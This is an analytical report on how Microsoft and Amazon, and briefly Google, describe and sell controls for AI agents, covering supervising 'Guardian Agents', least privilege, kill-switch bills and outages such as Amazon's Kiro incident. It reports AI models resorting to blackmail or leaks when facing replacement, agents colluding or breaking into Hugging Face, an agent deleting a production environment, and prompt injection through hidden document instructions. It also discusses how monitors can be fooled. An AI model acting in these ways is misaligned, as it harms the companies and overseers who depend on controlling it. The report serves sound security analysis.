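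The phrase "regardless of their origin" also has some independent support. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, giving each an ordinary business goal, an email account and confidential data. When a model faced replacement, or its goal clashed with the company's interests, it sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked information. Every model tested showed some of this behaviour, according to Joshua Berkowitz's *When AI becomes the insider threat*. The researchers built the scenarios to provoke conflict, so the test shows that models from several developers can behave this way but provides little evidence of how often they do so in ordinary office work.

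Microsoft has its own evidence on collusion. Its researchers attacked a live internal platform with more than 100 agents running different models, and Microsoft concluded that some risks emerge only when agents interact. In the company's earlier experiments with simulated marketplaces, agents quickly shared information and coordinated, and failures spread just as quickly. Together with the Hugging Face breach, this evidence supports the claim that agents *can* collude, but not Gallot's stronger claim that they *will*.

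Microsoft's warning that frontier models "cannot be trusted" fits the rest of its proposals only if it means that no company should give a model unlimited access just because it has behaved well so far. That claim is right, and it is equally true of a newly hired accountant. A stronger reading, that nobody should rely on a model for anything important, would rule out Microsoft's own remedy, because a Guardian Agent is also an AI system.

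### Does an unpredictable agent need an AI supervisor?

An agent needs continuous supervision when it can do harm that is hard to undo. Unpredictability alone isn't enough to justify supervision, since a die is unpredictable but harmless. The first remedy is therefore to take away the agent's means of doing harm.

Least privilege reduces risk without eliminating it, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026) points out. Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that handles expense claims. The agent reads a document from outside the company that contains hidden instructions, then tries to do something unrelated to expenses. It needs access to documents and the expense system to do its job, so the company can't eliminate the risk by taking that access away.

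*Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes Microsoft's response, which works in stages. Microsoft's software gives every agent a risk score and updates it continuously, using signals from the company's identity, device, cloud and network tools. When the expense agent strays from its job, its score rises. At first it may lose permission to change records but still be able to read them. If the score rises further, the software can hold the agent's more serious actions until a person approves them. At the highest scores, the software isolates the agent or shuts it down. Guardian Agents investigate why the score changed and can recommend or impose containment. People set the policies and approval rules.

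Much of this can be done without an AI supervisor. Once there is a score, an ordinary program can apply a rule such as "above 70, read only." A cap on total refunds per complaint would also stop the customer-service agent that splits one large refund into many small ones, if someone thought of the cap in advance. The case for an AI supervisor is that it might detect an odd pattern that nobody thought to write a rule for.

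Gallot's other reason is scale. Mynavi News reports Microsoft's argument that security staff can't examine every alert once a company runs thousands or hundreds of thousands of agents. For example, if 10,000 agents each perform 200 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each action, checking all two million would take about 16,700 hours, or some 2,100 people working eight-hour days. But if fixed rules can safely allow or refuse all but one action in a thousand, only 2,000 remain, which two people could almost finish checking in a day. So whether a company needs AI supervision depends on how many of its agents' actions simple rules can handle, and that will differ between an agent that books meeting rooms and one that writes software.

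Human approval also has weaknesses. The Digital Defense Report calls overreliance on human review "a systemic risk", partly because the system that decides when to ask a person is often exposed to attack. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of those two million actions, reviewers face 20,000 false alarms a day, and tired people approve things without reading them.

An AI supervisor may share the weakness of the agent it supervises. As an invented example, suppose an attacker tries 100 documents with hidden instructions and ten of them fool the expense agent. If the supervisor independently misses one harmful action in ten, about one attack gets through. If the supervisor runs on a similar model, reads the same documents, and is fooled by half of those that fooled the agent, five get through. A buyer should therefore ask what model the supervisor runs on and whether it reads the same untrusted text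 as the agent.

Rival vendors have doubts too. Steve Wilson, of the security company Exabeam, told Computer Weekly, in *Exabeam* (2025), that companies should treat agents as insider threats but that using AI to police AI may be impractical. In Global Security Mag's *Are AI agents the next insider threat?*, Kevin Surace, who runs the authentication company TokenCore, said that another agent's approval is "not acceptable" for consequential actions. He wants a fingerprint and a trusted device instead. Both men have a commercial interest in a different remedy, since Exabeam sells software that analyses behaviour and TokenCore sells authentication. Surace may still be right about irreversible payments, where Microsoft's design also allows for human approval. The vendors and Microsoft disagree about how much else to leave to the supervising AI.

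### Controls outside the model

Nadella's essay supplies the principle behind the products. A company should be able to control a model that it can't explain or predict, so the limits on what the model can do must sit outside it. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists seven rules that follow. A company should:

- use different models, so that none is the only check on its own work
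- keep tamper-resistant records of every meaningful action
- keep testing whole systems, failures included
- decide independently what a model can reach and do
- keep audits independent of the model under audit
- contain models from the start, with a person able to stop one mid-task
- disclose incidents promptly to those affected

Outside controls are a good idea and quite an old one. Clubic traces them to a 1970s security rule that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the mechanism that limits its permissions. Computer scientists call such a mechanism a reference monitor, and in the classic version it must also be small and simple enough for people to check thoroughly. A list of permissions can meet that condition, but a Guardian Agent built on a large model can't, because nobody can yet read through a model's weights and confirm what it will do.

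Nadella himself warned against "nested black boxes". Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags 'black box' AI risks* explains the phrase as an opaque model working inside an opaque system while another opaque model monitors it. Nine days later, Microsoft announced AI agents that monitor other AI agents, and Nadella presented the launch as putting his principle into practice. Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that "trusted" AI agents carry serious security and safety implications* asked who would monitor the monitoring agents.

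The two positions can be partly reconciled. Nadella accepted using one model to help check another, as long as it wasn't the only safeguard, and Microsoft describes fixed controls around the agents as well as Guardian Agents. The important design choice is how much a Guardian Agent can do without human approval. If it can only remove permissions, an attacker who fools it can prevent it from intervening or make it disrupt legitimate work, but can't use it to give a working agent more power. If it can also restore permissions or rewrite the rules it enforces, an attacker could use it to gain access. Microsoft says that people keep control of policy, but also that Guardian Agents use what they learn to strengthen policies. A buyer should ask whether those changes take effect before a person approves them.

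Gallot argued that security systems should examine not only a model's actions but also its chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before answering, to learn whether its intent fits the task. Nadella called this transparency non-negotiable, but cautioned that what a model writes isn't yet a reliable account of how it reached its output. Peter Vincent, the chief technology officer of another security vendor, argues in *The key to agentic security* that monitoring the chain of thought doesn't solve the problem, because security can't depend on telling deception from error. Gallot partly answered this objection when she wrote that transparency would make containment smarter but would not replace it. Supervisors can stop an agent over a suspicious chain of thought, but they shouldn't treat a reassuring one as a reason to let it proceed.

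### What Microsoft sells

Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*, treated Gallot's statement as an admission. The statement was also part of a product launch. Nadim Abdo, who runs identity and network access at Microsoft, published the companion announcement that morning, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026). It presented new capabilities in Microsoft 365 E7, the company's premium office licence, and in Project Perception, a system of security agents that Microsoft had introduced in July and to which it now added the Guardian Agents.

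E7 includes Agent 365, which finds, registers and governs a company's agents. According to Beam AI, a software vendor, Agent 365 became generally available on 1 May 2026 at $15 per user per month, or as part of E7 at $99. A company with 10,000 users would therefore pay $1.8 million a year for Agent 365 alone, or about $11.9 million for E7. E7 covers much more than security. It also includes Microsoft's AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the same licence provides both AI that needs supervision and the tools to supervise it.

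Microsoft doesn't routinely report revenue for its security business. The best-known figure comes from January 2023, when Nadella told investors that security revenue had passed $20 billion over the previous twelve months. That figure is too old to show how much the business earns now, but the business was already very large before anyone sold Guardian Agents.

Microsoft also earns money from the agents it warns about. It sells tools for building them, and the 60 kinds of agent its discovery software now looks for on employees' machines include GitHub Copilot, made by its own GitHub unit. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026) relays the technology site TechCrunch's criticism that the approach is self-serving, because Microsoft invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, sells cloud services to OpenAI, builds models itself, and wants customers to buy its security tools rather than the labs' own. Nadella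 says companies should separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", and Microsoft hopes to sell them the tools for exercising that authority as well as much of the intelligence.

These interests conflict. Microsoft sells fewer controls if customers ignore the warning, but customers stop buying agents if they take it too seriously. The company does best when customers worry enough to pay for supervision but not enough to delay buying agents. In *securing ai*, a page promoting Ignite sessions, Microsoft told customers that "the answer isn't blanket blocking or unrestricted access." That may well be right, but a company that sells both agents and controls would say so in any case. The advice also omits the cheapest remedy, which is to deploy fewer agents until the controls are proven.

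Microsoft's warning can be correct even though the company has a product to sell. It is more credible if people without the same product to sell also give it. RUSI and Apollo Research made the insider comparison for their own reasons, and Anthropic published results that reflected badly on its own models as well as other companies'. The warning also carries a small risk for Microsoft, because a customer whose Copilot agent misbehaves can now quote the company's head of security on whether to trust the agent's model.

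There is less evidence for Microsoft's remedy than for its warning. Windows Central wrote in October that Project Perception was still not widely available, so few outsiders can have tested how often Guardian Agents catch a misbehaving agent or stop one that has done nothing wrong. Under30CEO defends the approach by comparing it to hiring outside auditors. That supports outside checks in general but doesn't help Microsoft much, since an auditor normally can't own shares in the company it audits.

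### Microsoft's own record

Microsoft's authority on this subject depends partly on how well it protects itself, which the US government has publicly examined once. In 2023 attackers linked to China broke into email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including senior American officials. They had obtained a key that let them forge proof of identity. The State Department, a customer, noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the attack and that its security culture was "inadequate."

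The board found a gap between what Microsoft said publicly and what it knew. In September 2023 the company published an account of how the attackers had probably obtained the key. By November it had told the board that the account was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public version until March 2024, after repeated questions. This happened before Gallot returned to Microsoft and had nothing to do with AI agents. The same board cannot easily check what has changed since, because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

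Microsoft responded to the attack with the Secure Future Initiative, which it launched in November 2023 and expanded after the board reported. Nadella told staff that if they had to choose between security and another priority, they should "do security." In April 2025 the company reported that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the work, and that of 28 objectives, five were nearly complete and 11 had made significant progress. It also said that 92% of employee productivity accounts used phishing-resistant login. In November 2025, the month of Bell's post, it reported 99.6% for employees and devices. The two percentages measure slightly different things, and both are Microsoft's own figures. Still, they are specific claims about a weakness of the kind the board criticised, and Microsoft would run a serious risk with its regulators and shareholders if it invented them.

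Those figures measure how people log in, not whether Microsoft contains its own agents. Bell wrote that agents Microsoft can't monitor "simply are not permitted to operate in our environment." To check this, an outsider would need to know how many agents run inside Microsoft, what share of them have an identity and a named owner, and how many the company has shut down. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published those numbers. It has published an account of the attack on its internal platform of 100 agents, which shows that it looks for problems in its own systems but not that it monitors every agent.

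Microsoft has tied some executive pay to security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses from that July. Nadella also asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year that had just ended, and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. The reduction makes Microsoft's promises somewhat more credible, but it was equal to only about 7% of his total pay that year, which was $79.1 million. Outsiders also see little of how the board's compensation committee grades each executive on security, and nothing obliges the committee to consider the security of AI agents.

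Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's AI products before others can, was less reassuring than Bell. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), published ten months before his post, the team concluded that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Bell told readers that "with proper controls, we can protect ourselves." The two statements can be reconciled, but the team's is closer to what Gallot later wrote. Part of the apparent change between Bell and Gallot may therefore reflect what the head of security chose to emphasise rather than anything new Microsoft had learned.

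In June 2025, outside researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit without the user clicking on anything. PECB's *The Insider You Never Hired* calls it the first publicly documented attack of that kind on an AI agent. Bell described the general danger five months later but didn't mention that researchers had found an instance of it in Copilot.

Windows offers the clearest comparison between what Microsoft says and what it releases. In late 2025 the company offered experimental features that let agents organise files, schedule meetings and send emails on a person's computer. The features carried a risk of prompt injection, which could lead to stolen data or malicious software, and Microsoft advised people to turn them on only "if you understand the security implications". ArnoldIT's *Microsoft Demonstrates Its Commitment to Security. Right, Copilot*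 (2025) mocked this advice because most users wouldn't understand them. Windows Central reports that Microsoft's remedy at the time was a set of principles for agents to follow, and that the company unveiled new infrastructure for containing agents in Windows only a couple of weeks before Gallot's post.

The features were off by default, and the early version gave agents separate accounts with limited access to files. Microsoft's warning was also honest. But Bell's method assumes a security team that assigns owners, maps data and watches logs, which home users don't have. Gallot's 2026 standard puts containment first because nobody can trust the model, and by that standard Microsoft released the agents too early. Microsoft could reply that experimenting with volunteers is how it learns to contain agents, which is a reasonable defence for users who understood what they were volunteering for.

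### The four questions

1. **Whose risk does it describe?** Mainly the customers' exposure to agents that they deploy themselves. Gallot's phrase "regardless of their origin" takes in Microsoft's own models, but she promised nothing about which models Microsoft will release. That remains a matter for the company's Frontier Governance Framework.

2. **What does Microsoft gain if people believe it?** Sales of E7, Agent 365 and Project Perception, and a position between customers and the AI labs. It loses if people believe the warning so thoroughly that they put off buying agents.

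3. **What can an outsider check?** Whether agents from different developers misbehave in tests, what the licences contain, what Microsoft released and when, and what the Cyber Safety Review Board found. Customers will be able to measure how well Guardian Agents work once enough of them have the product. How Microsoft supervises its own agents is largely out of sight.

4. **Does the evidence show a match, a partial match, a gap, or nothing checkable?** A partial match. Microsoft tests groups of agents internally, as a company that believed Gallot would, and it now offers the controls she recommends. The Windows features count against it, because they reached users before the fuller containment did. Bell's claim that Microsoft keeps out every agent it can't monitor is uncheckable, and the proven gap over the stolen key belongs to 2023 and 2024.

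## Amazon's case for engineering controls and light regulation

Amazon's leaders, like Microsoft's, tell customers to put controls around AI models instead of relying on the models to behave safely. They also tell governments to leave the building of models largely alone. The main speaker is Stephen Schmidt, who became Amazon's chief security officer in 2022 after 12 years as CISO of AWS, according to an undated interview in The Stack. He also receives the report when an Amazon model crosses one of the company's danger thresholds.

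### Three statements in eighteen months

In June 2025 Schmidt told Bloomberg News that regulation of any kind "tends to retard progress." He preferred to let industry work out the right standards, "and that will be driven by our customers," according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Security Chief Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation* (2025). Officials at other large technology companies were asking for the same approach.

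By May 2026, Schmidt was focusing most on a risk that comes from inside companies, according to the episode notes for TechCrunch's podcast interview *Amazon's Steve Schmidt on why your AI agents are your biggest security* (2026). Part of that risk is shadow AI, the AI tools that staff use without the security team's approval. Schmidt's remedies were to give agents identities, so that Amazon can trace every agent's action back to a human, and to limit what agents can reach. In practice, a company has to inventory its agents first, because it can't contain the ones it hasn't found.

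In December 2026, Observer asked Schmidt what Amazon gets from joint projects such as the Frontier Model Forum and Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity initiative that Anthropic launched in April. He said Amazon was aiming less for business impact than for "societal impact." He added that it was "super super important" for the industry and for "the Western allies" not to "overly constrain model production."

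The first and third statements agree. The second is consistent with them if the danger comes from what a company lets an agent do rather than from the model itself. Otherwise, an executive who ranks agents among a company's worst risks might be expected to want limits on the models inside them.

Schmidt's view of the threat has changed more than his view of regulation. In The Stack's interview, which probably predates the podcast, he said it was important "not to overstate the threat" and that he had not yet seen AI carry out an entire attack on its own. By May 2026, TechCrunch reported, he had seen attackers at every skill level become more capable and faster. Light regulation could be the right policy in both situations, but he has apparently never said in public what evidence would persuade him that models need tighter rules.

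### The argument for controlling deployment

A model can't delete a database until somebody connects it to one and gives it a password. Suppose one company has a model summarise press releases, with no power to change anything, and another has the same model maintain the software behind a hospital's appointments. If the model misreads an instruction, the first company gets a bad summary and the second may lose a week of bookings. A rule about the model would apply equally to both companies, so it would probably be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Each company knows its own situation and can set permissions to suit it.

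Permissions also protect against faults that nobody has diagnosed. An agent might try to delete the bookings because it misunderstood a request, because an attacker hid instructions in a file, or because its training produced a goal that its developers didn't want. If it has no permission to delete them, it can't, whatever the cause. A company can therefore use models safely for this task before anyone has solved the problem of giving them good goals.

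The last step in the argument is that restricting models may hurt defenders, who use capable models to find flaws in software before attackers do. A country that holds its own developers back may lose some of these tools while developers elsewhere carry on, which is presumably why Schmidt mentioned allies. The conclusion is that governments should regulate the production of models lightly, and companies should strictly limit what agents can do.

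Writers outside the cloud industry have made similar arguments. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* advocates resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and warns that drastic measures based on the premise that superintelligent AI is hard to control would make things much worse. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, from August 2025, points out that people have always delegated work to others whose goals might differ from their own, and have developed ways to supervise them well enough.

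In the same article, the author describes testing a coding agent that asked permission before each risky command. He often didn't understand what the agent wanted to do, got tired of approving commands, and started giving it blanket permission for many common ones. He quotes the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had predicted something like this on a larger scale, with competition pushing companies to cut back on expensive human checks. The author thinks better methods of supervision can avoid that choice. He may be right, but the deployment argument assumes that millions of customers will keep up their controls under commercial pressure, and he relaxed his own while working alone at his computer.

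### Garman and the emergency brake

On 23 November 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, published a 1,300-word essay that turned this argument into general advice. Hindustan Times quotes him as writing that trust comes from "engineering systems so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them." He argued that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer, and that developers should stress-test their controls and monitor models continuously. *'Get the foundation right'* (Moore, 2026) reports that he also urged companies to be bold in deploying AI.

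Garman was criticizing the idea of a kill switch. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*. A Senate bill announced in September proposed an "emergency button." Garman replied that drivers rely on ordinary brakes, steering and suspension, and keep the emergency brake as a last resort.

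The practical objections to a kill switch are serious. IT Brew reports that stopping a model would also stop services that rely on it, that it is unclear whether the vendor or the customer would control the switch, and that an agent capable of escaping its limits might also be able to disable the switch. These objections don't rule out having one. Garman accepts an emergency brake as a last resort, and the House bill, as IT Brew describes it, requires developers to be able to stop a model but doesn't tell them to depend on that ability. His disagreement with the bill is therefore smaller than the headlines about his essay suggest. His position is also close to that of Satya Nadella, who had called for an emergency brake six weeks earlier and wanted most of the same outside controls.

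Garman's comparison with cars is awkward for Schmidt's position. Governments, rather than carmakers and their customers, set minimum standards for ordinary brakes, and a car that fails them can't be sold. A reader could reasonably conclude from the analogy that AI needs engineering controls and that the law should require them.

Hindustan Times also reports that Amazon had previously called for more rigorous testing and said that AI labs should release models only when they are safe. That would limit the models themselves, not only their deployment. It is consistent with Schmidt's December remark if "overly constrain" means something stricter than a safety test before release. But hardly anyone favours excessive limits, so without an example of one, the remark gives little indication of which laws Amazon would oppose.

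### Harms that no customer can contain

The deployment argument works when the company that sets an agent's permissions also suffers if they are wrong. But Hugging Face hadn't deployed the agents that attacked it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* notes that OpenAI was running them as research systems with reduced safeguards. The attack happened during an internal test, so no OpenAI customer had set the agents' permissions either.

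A defender of Schmidt could answer that OpenAI was itself the deployer and that better controls would have stopped its agents. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, agrees that known methods would have prevented the incident, siding with security practitioners against AI safety researchers who saw mainly a failure to align the models. But it also says that controlling agents is not a solved problem. It concludes that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, that policymakers should make this liability clear, and that standards for how the companies govern themselves should help set the pace of development. So even some of the better-known advocates of treating AI as an ordinary technology want more from government than Schmidt did in 2025.

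Schmidt's approach to standards works for harm that customers bear themselves, but not for harm to strangers, for a reason long familiar in economics. Suppose a control costs a company $100,000 a year and prevents $300,000 of expected harm, of which $50,000 would fall on the company and $250,000 on strangers. The control is worth having, but the company loses $50,000 a year by buying it, so a standard "driven by our customers" will leave it out. If the law makes the company pay for harm to strangers, buying the control saves it $200,000 a year, and it will do so without a rule requiring it.

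Criminals pose an even harder problem for the argument, because they deploy models too and won't limit their own agents. Garman supplied evidence for this in his keynote at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, which opened a week after his essay was published. According to his figures, quoted in ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026), the industry logged about 18,000 new software vulnerabilities in 2020 and now logs about that many every month, while the time from discovering a flaw to exploiting it has "collapsed from months down into minutes." A company can set its own agents' permissions perfectly and still be breached by an attacker's agent that finds and exploits a flaw before anyone has written a fix.

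Removing a model's permissions cannot prevent some harms, because the model can cause them just by giving a user information. Amazon acknowledges this in its own Frontier Model Safety Framework, whose threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns a model that could give a non-expert interactive, expert-level instruction good enough to "reliably produce and deploy" one.

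AI companies already restrict who may use some models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 went on sale through AWS on 9 November, but customers can get Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model, only through Anthropic's verification programmes, Observer reports. Here the supplier checks the buyer, rather than limiting the production of models or relying on customers to apply controls. It can do this only while it keeps the weights to itself. At re:Invent, AWS unveiled Amazon Ergo, an open-weight model for coding agents. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it outside AWS, without AWS's logs, identities or permissions, so any protection Amazon wants third parties to have from Ergo must come from testing the model before release.

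Much of Schmidt's case holds despite these objections. For an agent that books travel or files expenses, good permissions probably matter more than any law about the model inside it. But the case fails for models that would be dangerous if used by someone who doesn't want controls, and most proposals for regulation are about those models.

### What Amazon stands to gain

AWS sold $46 billion of cloud services in the third quarter of 2026, up 39.3%, or about $13 billion, on a year earlier. Some of that comes from training models. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* calls AWS the primary training partner for Anthropic. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, and sells access to Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock, its service for building with different companies' models. A law that slowed frontier model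 production could therefore reduce Amazon's computing revenue, the value of its stake and the range of models it can sell. Schmidt may be sincere in saying that Amazon cares less about the business impact, but outsiders can't test that, and the policy he recommends is also the profitable one for Amazon.

Amazon also earns money from the engineering controls it argues for. At re:Invent, Garman presented a strategy called "Trust in Depth," with four parts named Scope, Know, Bound and Observe. Under Scope, IAM for Agents gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. Two more services, AWS Greenlight and AWS Assurance, cover governance and compliance. AWS Continuum, a security platform that uses agents and was launched in June, gained tools for checking software from customers' suppliers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joined Garman on stage and said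 that OpenAI's security models would be available through Bedrock.

InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) describes an AWS product that applies containment. Cloud customers often run software in containers, packages that share a single kernel, the core of the operating system. Code that exploits a flaw in the kernel may be able to reach neighbouring containers. Nitro Sandboxes instead run each workload in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw still has to escape the virtual machine to reach other workloads.

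AWS doesn't charge extra for the sandboxes, but they have drawbacks. Workloads inside them can't use a graphics processor directly, so they suit an agent's tools better than a large model. On machines whose processors run two threads per core, customers get half the computing power. A customer that needed 100 such machines for its agents might need 200 to run them all in sandboxes, and it would rent the extra 100 from AWS. Customers also have to switch the sandboxes on, so those who worry least about their agents are likely to go without them.

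Amazon's advice can be good even though the company has a commercial interest in it. That interest is more relevant to what its executives leave out. AWS can sell an agent identity service, but it might have to pay for legal liability over what agents do to third parties.

### Amazon's own agents

Schmidt says customers often ask which controls Amazon uses in its own business, and the company has answered in general terms. In The Stack's interview, he described a security review that most teams must pass before launching a service or feature. The security organisation can therefore delay ordinary launches, although Amazon hasn't said whether the same review can stop the launch of an AI model. Amazon also trained language models on its past reviews to flag similar weaknesses in new software for a person to examine. Schmidt said that Amazon doesn't put code written by a language model into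 production without human review, because the models "are not perfect."

Amy Herzog, the CISO of AWS, talks more about what agents do for her staff. At re:Invent in December 2025 she said she was "optimistic about what a boon this will be for defenders." ITPro's *AWS CISO Amy Herzog thinks AI agents will be a 'boon'* explains how her team handles the huge number of newly reported software flaws. Automated analysis comes first, and people take the harder cases, using background gathered by agents. She reported a "500% increase" in the team's ability to "piece together information," but didn't say in what unit. The claim that agents save her staff tedious work is believable, but the figure should be given no weight until Amazon explains it.

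Her colleague Hart Rossman told ITPro that staff who consulted an agent during security incidents asked it about 11 questions on average, which used up some of the time it was supposed to save. Amazon then tried to give them the same result in two questions. Both executives were describing agents that prepare information for a person to act on, which is a fairly safe use. Schmidt expected agents to start taking some corrective actions automatically, within limits that Amazon would set.

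### The Kiro interruption

Within weeks of Herzog's remarks, an Amazon agent with too much access caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system that customers used, and Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. The Financial Times reported this in early 2026 in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. It also reported a second incident involving Amazon's AI tools.

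In a rebuttal that GeekWire called "unusually pointed," Amazon attributed the event to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI." The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. In the statement, Amazon didn't say how long the interruption lasted, but it listed a new safeguard, mandatory peer review for production access.

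The two accounts agree that engineers used Kiro, that it had access it shouldn't have had, and that a service went down. They differ over what to call the cause. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, and its explanation, that the permissions were at fault, is what its executives' theory would lead us to expect. But Cost Explorer would not have gone down without both the excessive permissions and Kiro's choice to delete the environment. Amazon treats an agent's behaviour as part of the risk when it tells customers to limit agents because software sometimes acts in unexpected ways, but it leaves that behaviour out when it calls its own case "not AI".

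Amazon's statements also seem to conflict over the second incident. The company told the Financial Times that "in both instances" the cause was user error, and that the second had no effect on a "customer facing AWS service." Its rebuttal then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false." Both statements can be true if the second event happened but didn't affect AWS, though someone who read only the rebuttal would probably conclude that there had been only one event. Amazon's internal report would settle this, but the company never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

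As an outage this was minor. It is more interesting as a test of the advice that Amazon gives to others:

| Advice | What Amazon says it does | What the public record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each agent's actions to a person | Traces every action | No published figures or audit |
| Have a person review AI-written code before production | Reviews it | Peer review for production access became mandatory only after the Kiro interruption |
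| Give an agent no more access than its operator, and usually less | Garman's 2026 advice to customers | In 2025 a misconfigured role gave Kiro's users too much access; employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of an operator |
| Release models only when they are safe | Tests its Nova models against its own thresholds | Published evaluations of Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite |

The second row comes closest to a gap between what Amazon says and what it does. But Schmidt was talking about code, and Kiro may have changed a running system without anyone putting new code into production. His interview is also undated. The evidence shows that Amazon's controls had a hole he didn't mention, but not that he said anything false.

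The Nova evaluations don't address the concern about Kiro, because an agent can be far below all of Amazon's danger thresholds and still delete the wrong environment.

### Advice that needs no permissions

Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week of March 2026. One blocked checkout, account access and pricing for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. A briefing note for an internal meeting mentioned a "trend of incidents" and "Gen-AI assisted changes." The contributing factors it listed included uses of generative AI for which safeguards "are not yet fully established," according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted a CNBC report that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Outsiders cannot tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or softened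 an embarrassing finding.

Amazon replied that the outages were unrelated to one another, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. In the one case it acknowledged, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

This small case shows a limit in Garman's approach. Restricting the tool's permissions wouldn't have helped, because the engineer made the change using their own access. Amazon said the underlying cause was that its system let one user's error spread too far, and limiting that spread would be a sensible fix whether the advice came from a person or an AI tool. But a company that audits only its agents' actions would miss the harm people cause by following an agent's advice. Schmidt's suggestion that a second model check important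 output might catch some of it, unless that model relies on the same outdated wiki.

### Who checks the controls

Madelein van der Hout, a senior analyst at the research company Forrester, told Observer that AWS's AgentCore service can give an agent an identity, restrict its access, apply policies to its actions and record what it does. But large companies run agents across several clouds and many suppliers' software, and she doesn't think the industry has fully solved how to govern them all together. She also said that if one provider supplies much of the infrastructure, the software that runs the agents and the security controls, customers "still need ways to test whether those controls work as intended." She said this need for independent assurance applies to any major cloud provider.

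The need for independent evidence follows from Garman's own statement that promises about intentions don't build trust. A cloud provider's description of its controls is also a promise until somebody tests them. AWS Assurance may help customers with compliance, but AWS runs it, so it can't provide independent evidence about AWS.

A customer could hire an outside tester to plant a document with hidden instructions and see whether an agent that reads it can open a file beyond its permissions. The tester could then check that the log recorded the attempt. Homeland Security Newswire also recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and confirms that they can no longer reach any system. The drill should involve several agents working together, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do as a group. A customer can run both tests without access to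 AWS's internal systems. Only an auditor with access to Amazon's internal logs could find out how Amazon controls its own agents, and Amazon didn't sign the White House accord that provides for outside auditors.

### The four questions for Amazon

1. Whose risk do the statements describe? Mostly the customers' exposure to agents that they deploy. Schmidt and Herzog also describe how Amazon uses agents itself. Harm to people who are neither Amazon nor its customers is largely missing from the case for light regulation, although Amazon's own safety framework deals with some of it, and the company signed an open letter on AI-enabled attacks in August 2026.

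2. What does Amazon gain if people believe them? More models to train, host and sell, a more valuable stake in Anthropic, demand for its agent-control products, and fewer legal duties. It would lose customers' trust if its controls failed badly in public.

3. What can an outsider check? Customers can test AWS's products on their own agents. Anyone can read Amazon's framework and its Nova evaluations. Amazon's internal reports on Kiro and the March outages are private, as are the records that would show whether it really traces every agent's action to a person.

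4. Does the evidence show a match, a partial match, a gap, or nothing checkable? A partial match. Amazon tests its models before release, sells the controls it recommends, and tightened its own access rules after the Kiro interruption. That interruption also shows that in December 2025 at least one internal tool was working without the limits that Garman now urges on everyone else. Schmidt's claim that Amazon traces every agent's action to a human is uncheckable.

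## Google's warnings about attackers who use AI

Microsoft's and Amazon's executives have mostly warned about AI agents that their customers deploy. Google's security executives have talked more about criminals and foreign governments that use AI to break into systems. Some of their statements were forecasts that are now old enough to check against events.

### Forecasts and findings, in order

In late 2025 Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said on a Google Cloud podcast that criminals already used AI for small jobs such as spell-checking phishing emails. She said it was "just a matter of time" before somebody combined such uses into a complete attack kit. ThreatCluster's *AI-powered cyberattack kits are 'just a matter of time,' warns Google exec* quotes her worst fear, that someone could tell a model to hack any company and get full control of one of its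 machines within a week. But she also said the change might not feel shocking, because defenders would have the same tools, and that a well-meaning person might even release a worm that repairs the flaws it finds.

Her colleague Anton Chuvakin feared it might happen through a repeat of Metasploit, a toolkit for authorised security testing that, about 20 years ago, made attack techniques easy to use.

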